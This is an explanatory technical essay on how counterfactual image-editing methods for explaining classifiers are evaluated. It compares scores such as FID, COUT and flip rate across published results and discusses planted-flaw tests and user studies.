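Researchers compare editing methods mostly by automatic scores, such as flip rate and FID. These scores measure whether an edit changes the decision, looks realistic and leaves most of the image alone. None of them directly measures whether the changed features are the ones the classifier uses, and a method can improve several of them just by changing the image less.

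### How the scores work

The flip rate is the share of attempted edits that change the classifier's prediction to the target class, so a faint adversarial pattern that does this counts as much as a visible change such as a new beak.

FID compares two sets of images, usually the edits and the originals. A network called InceptionV3 turns each image into a list of features, and the score is

FID = ‖μᵣ − μₑ‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σₑ − 2(ΣᵣΣₑ)^½)

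where μᵣ and μₑ are the average features of the real and edited images, Σᵣ and Σₑ are their covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Since an edited image shares many pixels with its original, comparing the two sets directly makes the edits look more realistic than they are. The split-sample version, sFID, therefore divides the images into groups, compares the edits from one group with originals from another, and averages the results.

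COUT measures how few pixels an edit needs. The program sorts the pixels by how much the edit changed them and copies them into the original in M steps, the most changed first. It then calculates the average score of a class k along the way:

A(k) = (1/M) Σ ½ [p(k|x⁽ᵐ⁾) + p(k|x⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾)]

COUT = A(target class) − A(original class)

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original, x⁽ᴹ⁾ is the finished edit, and the sum runs from m = 0 to M − 1. (Sobieski and colleagues print a minus sign inside the brackets, evidently a slip, since the intermediate steps would then cancel out.)

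COUT ranges from −1 to 1. In a made-up example with two classes and four steps, the target score might start at 0 and rise to 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, which gives a COUT of 0.55. If the scores after the four steps were 0, 0, 0.1 and 1.0 instead, COUT would be −0.70, even though both edits change the decision completely. A high COUT doesn't guarantee an explanation. The one-pixel attacks that Browne and Swift describe would score close to 1 with enough steps, because the first step already contains the whole change.

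S3 (SimSiam similarity) is the cosine similarity between a network's feature vectors for the original and edited images. It equals 1 if the two images are identical.

Two further scores need labelled attributes, such as lipstick or glasses, so researchers use them mainly for portraits. Lower is better for both. The mean number of attributes changed (MNAC) is the average number of attributes that a second network classifies differently after the edit. The correlation difference (CD) measures how far the attribute changes depart from how the attributes normally vary together.

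### Smiles and zebras

Zeng and colleagues collected results for edits that add or remove a smile. The oldest method in their comparison, DiVE, searches the latent space of a VAE.

| Method | FID | sFID | Attributes changed | CD | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVE | 107.0 | – | 7.41 | – | – |
| DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 2.63 | 1.82 | 0.65 |
| LDCE | 13.6 | 25.8 | 2.44 | 1.68 | 0.34 |
| ECED | 7.56 | 24.9 | 1.32 | 5.08 | 0.84 |
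| ACE with l1 distance | 3.21 | 20.2 | 1.56 | 2.61 | 0.55 |
| RCSB (region-constrained) | 3.04 | 20.0 | 1.22 | 3.22 | 0.83 |
| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 18.1 | 1.41 | 2.67 | 0.69 |
| CLEAR | 2.18 | 17.4 | 1.30 | 2.28 | 0.65 |

Recent methods improve greatly on DiVE by any measure, but which one ranks first depends on the score. CLEAR has the best FID and sFID, RCSB changes the fewest attributes, LDCE has the lowest correlation difference, and ECED has the highest COUT. The gaps between methods also depend on the score. DiME's FID is more than five times ACE's, but its sFID is only 1.4 times ACE's.

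Improving MNAC can worsen CD. A smile usually raises the cheeks and may open the mouth, so an edit that makes all these changes has a worse MNAC but can have a better CD than one that changes only the lips. This may be why ECED, which confines its edits to a fixed region, changes few attributes but has by far the worst CD. Neither score involves the classifier. If a classifier responds only to the lips, an edit that changes only the lips describes it correctly, even if the resulting face looks unusual.

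The results for turning sorrels into zebras and zebras into sorrels are less uniform:

| Method | FID | sFID | S3 | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE with l1 distance | 84.5 | 122.7 | 0.92 | −0.45 | 47.0% |
| DVCE | 33.1 | 43.9 | 0.62 | −0.21 | 57.8% |
| MaskDiME | 32.5 | 39.7 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 99.7% |
| CLEAR | 24.3 | 31.3 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 99.9% |
| RCSB (region-constrained) | 8.0 | 16.2 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 94.7% |

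More than half of ACE's edits fail to change the classifier's decision, yet they have a higher S3 than RCSB's. S3 measures similarity to the original image, which is easy to achieve if the edit doesn't have to change the decision.

The table also combines figures from several papers. Sobieski and colleagues took ACE's results from Farid and colleagues but ran DVCE themselves, after tuning it on some of these images. Small differences between methods therefore mean little, though RCSB's lead in FID is too large to dismiss for that reason.

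### Unchanged photographs score best

Boreiko and colleagues point out that a method that changes nothing, or almost nothing, would get the best FID. Failed edits can therefore improve the score. Suppose FID is computed on a single feature that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the originals. FID is then the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If every edit raises the feature by 2, FID is 4. If a random half of the edits leave the image unchanged and the rest still raise the feature by 2, the mean rises by 1, the standard deviation becomes 1.41, and FID falls to 1.17.

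Splitting the sample doesn't remove this advantage, because a photograph that an edit leaves unchanged is still a real photograph. To counter it, Boreiko and colleagues' realism score also includes edits of images from ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, two collections of images unlike ordinary ImageNet photographs. An edit has to change these images substantially before they resemble the dataset. For one robust classifier, l1.5 and l2 edits both had an FID of 8.4 on ordinary photographs, but on the outside images l1.5 edits scored 24.3 and l2 edits scored 22.8.

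Sobieski and colleagues' experiments with different editable regions show how misleading FID can be. These are their results for zebras and sorrels:

| Editable region | FID | sFID | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10–20% of the picture | 6.7 | 15.0 | 0.85 | 87.6% |
| Chosen by attribution, 20% | 9.5 | 17.4 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Exact outline of the animal | 32.8 | 41.5 | 0.74 | 98.9% |

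Edits to the random regions scored better on FID, sFID and COUT than edits to a region chosen for its importance to the classifier. They also had a lower FID than the best version of RCSB in the previous table. Edits within the exact outlines scored much worse, although they were confined to something a viewer can name.

Sobieski and colleagues explain that random regions often miss the pixels that matter most to the classifier, so the method leaves large parts of those regions unchanged. An exact outline requires it to redraw a whole animal, which moves the image further from the originals. The comparison also exaggerates the gap somewhat because the test with exact outlines used fewer photographs. These explanations confirm that FID measures how much the method had to redraw as well as how realistically it did so.

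Copying original pixels back after an edit, as CLEAR does, improves FID in a similar way. It also has some benefit beyond FID, lowering the average number of changed attributes from 1.61 to 1.30 in Zeng and colleagues' tests, but the restored pixels provide no new information about the classifier.

### What a generator adds and hides

Realism scores favour methods with a good generative model, and researchers disagree about whether explanations should use one. Boreiko and colleagues search directly over pixels so that the edit reflects the classifier "without the influence of an auxiliary model". They want to explain how a classifier works rather than produce the best-looking images.

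*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a generator's edit can mislead a viewer. Stable Diffusion might add a blob that resembles a bus, and the viewer would conclude that the bus changed the classifier's answer. The classifier may have reacted only to the changed pixels, without recognising a bus.

The argument for using a generator is that nobody can read the edit without one. For example, when SCE was run without its diffusion model, most of its successful edits to the artificial squares seemed to be adversarial. Leaving out the generator also doesn't ensure that the edit describes the intended classifier, because a pixel search needs a robust classifier to produce readable features. A generator-based method can keep the ordinary classifier, but the generator determines how the change looks.

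Those who accept a generator disagree about which one to use. Sobieski and colleagues prefer one trained on the same images as the classifier. Spanos and colleagues use one that has not been trained on the dataset, because training would pass on the dataset's biases and make the edits look better than they should. A generator trained on the same images may add features that merely occur alongside the target class in those images, while one trained on other images may add its own associations, perhaps including the blue eyes in SCE-LITE-HQ's edits towards "blond". Oueslati and colleagues' C-VCE combines the generator and classifier but mainly explains its own built-in classifier.

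Bender and colleagues argue that the field has put too much weight on image quality and small changes. They start from criteria that Swartout and Moore proposed in 1993 for explanations of expert systems, and apply three of them to images:

- Fidelity means that the change could plausibly occur in practice and that the classifier responds to it strongly, not just through a local quirk.
- Understandability means that only a few meaningful features change.
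- Sufficiency means that the user gets enough different edits to act on.

Realism is thus part of fidelity. Bender and colleagues use a diffusion model themselves, but they object to treating a realistic picture as proof of a faithful one. This position is more convincing than rejecting generators altogether, provided researchers have another way to test fidelity.

### Tests with a known answer

One such test is to plant a flaw in the training data and check whether the edits find it. Bender and colleagues did this with three kinds of image:

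- portraits with a copyright tag in the corner that accompanied smiling
- the artificial squares, with their misleading background brightness
- tissue slides in which all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another

The classifier trained on the squares relied on the background, partly because it covers many more pixels. A faithful edit should therefore change the background, even though this would worsen many locality scores. Bender and colleagues calculated how often the edits changed the dominant feature, as a percentage of how often that feature actually dominated the classifier's response. The result was 0% for DiME, 7% for FastDiME, 37% for ACE and 104% for SCE. SCE's value is above 100% because it changed the background slightly too often.

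They also checked the successful edits with a second imitation of the classifier. On the portraits with tags, only 12.4% of DiME's successful edits also changed this imitation's prediction, compared with 55.9% of ACE's and 100% of SCE's. This check may favour SCE, since SCE gets its gradients from another imitation of the same classifier.

A more independent test is whether the edits help to repair the classifier. A program plays the part of a user who knows the correct answers. If removing the tag makes the classifier call a smiling person serious, for example, the program can supply the edited portrait with the correct label, "smiling". The classifier then trains on the corrected examples, and the researchers test it on images without the misleading correlation. This gives the gain used in the earlier comparisons:

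gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error before

so an increase in accuracy from 60% to 80% is a gain of 50%. A negative gain means that the classifier got worse.

| Method | Tags: flip rate | Tags: gain | Squares: flip rate | Squares: gain | Tissue: flip rate | Tissue: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 37.8% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 7.0% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 3.0% | 31.9% | 9.3% | 93.0% | −3.8% |
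| FastDiME | 57.5% | 8.3% | 24.0% | −3.3% | 77.5% | 16.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 69.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% | 53.0% | 22.0% |

Flip rate was a poor guide to usefulness. On the tissue slides, DiME changed the classifier's decision most often but made the classifier slightly worse, while SCE changed the decision least often and improved the classifier most. On the portraits, ACE changed far fewer decisions than DiME, but its edits removed more than a third of the classifier's errors.

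Gain has an advantage over asking people which explanation they prefer, because people may favour one that matches what they already expect. But the simulated user never overlooks a tag or mistakes an adversarial pattern for a real change, as a person might. The planted flaws are also simple, and the results vary with the classifier. When Bender and colleagues replaced the ResNet-18 trained on the tagged portraits with a vision transformer, SCE still came first, but its gain fell from 69.6% to 30.9%.

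### Edits made without a classifier

If realism and flip rate were enough, a method could produce good explanations without consulting the classifier at all. He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, present a method that scores well on both without doing so. It starts with two sets of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours. StyleGAN2, a type of GAN, represents each scan by a latent code w, and a further network splits that code into two parts:

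w ≈ c + s

The common part c should contain whatever both sets share, and the salient part s whatever is specific to one set. To keep them separate, the network is trained to make two predictors fail. One predicts from c which set a scan came from, and the other predicts s from c. To add a tumour to a healthy scan, the program keeps the scan's c and adds the s of a scan with a tumour.

He and Gori then tested the edits on a separately trained classifier. These are the results for brain scans:

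| Method | Adding tumours: FID | Adding tumours: flip rate | Removing tumours: FID | Removing tumours: flip rate | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 38.6 | 97.7% | 39.4 | 89.5% | 21.4 |
| DiME | 38.4 | 94.7% | 48.8 | 74.1% | 294.1 |
| FastDiME | 32.4 | 90.5% | 51.4 | 69.6% | 16.1 |
| He and Gori | 27.5 | 95.3% | 37.5 | 91.4% | 0.25 |

He and Gori see it as an advantage that their edits are independent of the classifier, because this makes them less affected by its biases and shortcuts. That is useful to a doctor who wants to see how tumours change a scan, but someone checking a classifier is looking for those biases. If scans with tumours carried a hospital's mark, the method could add the mark whether or not the classifier used it. The high flip rates show that the classifier responds to the typical differences between the two sets, but not which ones.

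Describing the data correctly is also difficult. He and Gori acknowledge that images alone, without strong assumptions, don't determine the correct separation or reveal causes. In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) prove that images and their labels alone can almost never determine what a picture would have looked like if some feature of the world had been different, and that also knowing which features cause which is still not enough.

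In one example, a set of portraits, the men tend to be older and the women younger. An edit that makes a woman older may also turn her into a man, because age and gender are correlated in the data, although age doesn't cause gender. Age does affect hair colour, so some of the people made older should also go grey, but the data don't determine which ones.

Suppose that 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair, and that each person appears in only one photograph. The probability that a young person without grey hair would have it when old could be any of these:

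- 25%, if everyone who is grey when young would also be grey when old
- 40%, if hair colour at one age has no connection with hair colour at the other
- 50%, if nobody who is grey when young would be grey when old

The last possibility is biologically absurd, but all three produce identical photographs. Pan and Bareinboim therefore settle for a weaker guarantee, which preserves the features the user wants to keep.

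The proof doesn't rule out explaining a classifier, since anyone can run the classifier on an edited image and see its output. It does weaken the case for CD as a measure of quality, because CD uses correlations in the data as the standard for which attributes should change together. Correlations can't show whether making someone older should also change their gender.

### How people edit and judge images

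Few researchers have checked whether people find counterfactual edits helpful. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, estimate that only about 7% of more than 100 methods had been tested on users. In two studies, they asked people to make their own counterfactual edits of misclassified images and compared these with computed ones. Instead of looking for the smallest change, the participants made larger, meaningful changes that brought the image closer to a typical example of the target class.

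This is a reason to doubt scores that always favour smaller edits. But people edit according to their own idea of the class, which may differ from the classifier's, so their edits would probably miss a feature like the "granny smith" watermark.

Spanos and colleagues tried to measure this gap between people and classifiers. Their method, V-CECE, treats an edit as a list of objects to add, remove or replace. It compares the objects in a photograph with those in a similar photograph from the target class, and finds the list with the smallest total change, based on distances between words in WordNet. A diffusion model then makes one change at a time until the classifier's predicted class changes.

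The study used driving scenes in which the classifier decides whether a car should stop or move. Volunteers looked at the original image and the series of edits, marked where the answer should change, and judged whether the final image was free of noticeable errors. The Claude models in the study, from 2024 and early 2025, classified the scenes in response to a prompt.

| Classifier | Edits before the model changed its answer | Edits before people would change theirs | Final images without visible errors |
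|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 | 59.7% |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30.2% |
| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 | 56.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.37 | 80.0% |

In one scene, a car blocks the road. People thought the answer should change from "stop" to "move" once the car was gone, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its answer at that point. DenseNet, a standard image classifier, took six steps to change its answer. By then, the program had also removed a building and some pavement and left a halo in the picture.

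Spanos and colleagues conclude that the Claude models use concepts much as people do, whereas the conventional classifiers don't. On these driving scenes, ACE had a much better FID than V-CECE for DenseNet (1.02 against at least 81.9) and changed the classifier's decision 99.9% of the time. But Spanos and colleagues argue that the changes made by methods like ACE are often so subtle that users can't tell why the decision changed. V-CECE's changes are easy to put into words, but because its images are damaged, they don't show that DenseNet changed its answer because of the listed objects. Most classifiers became less confident as the edits accumulated, so the sixth edit may have worked because of the damage left by the first five.

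The test may also favour the Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet determined where to place new objects and what should appear behind removed ones, so the edited scenes may have been easier for it to interpret than for DenseNet. Spanos and colleagues describe the survey as an early result from a small group and plan to measure how much individual participants disagree.
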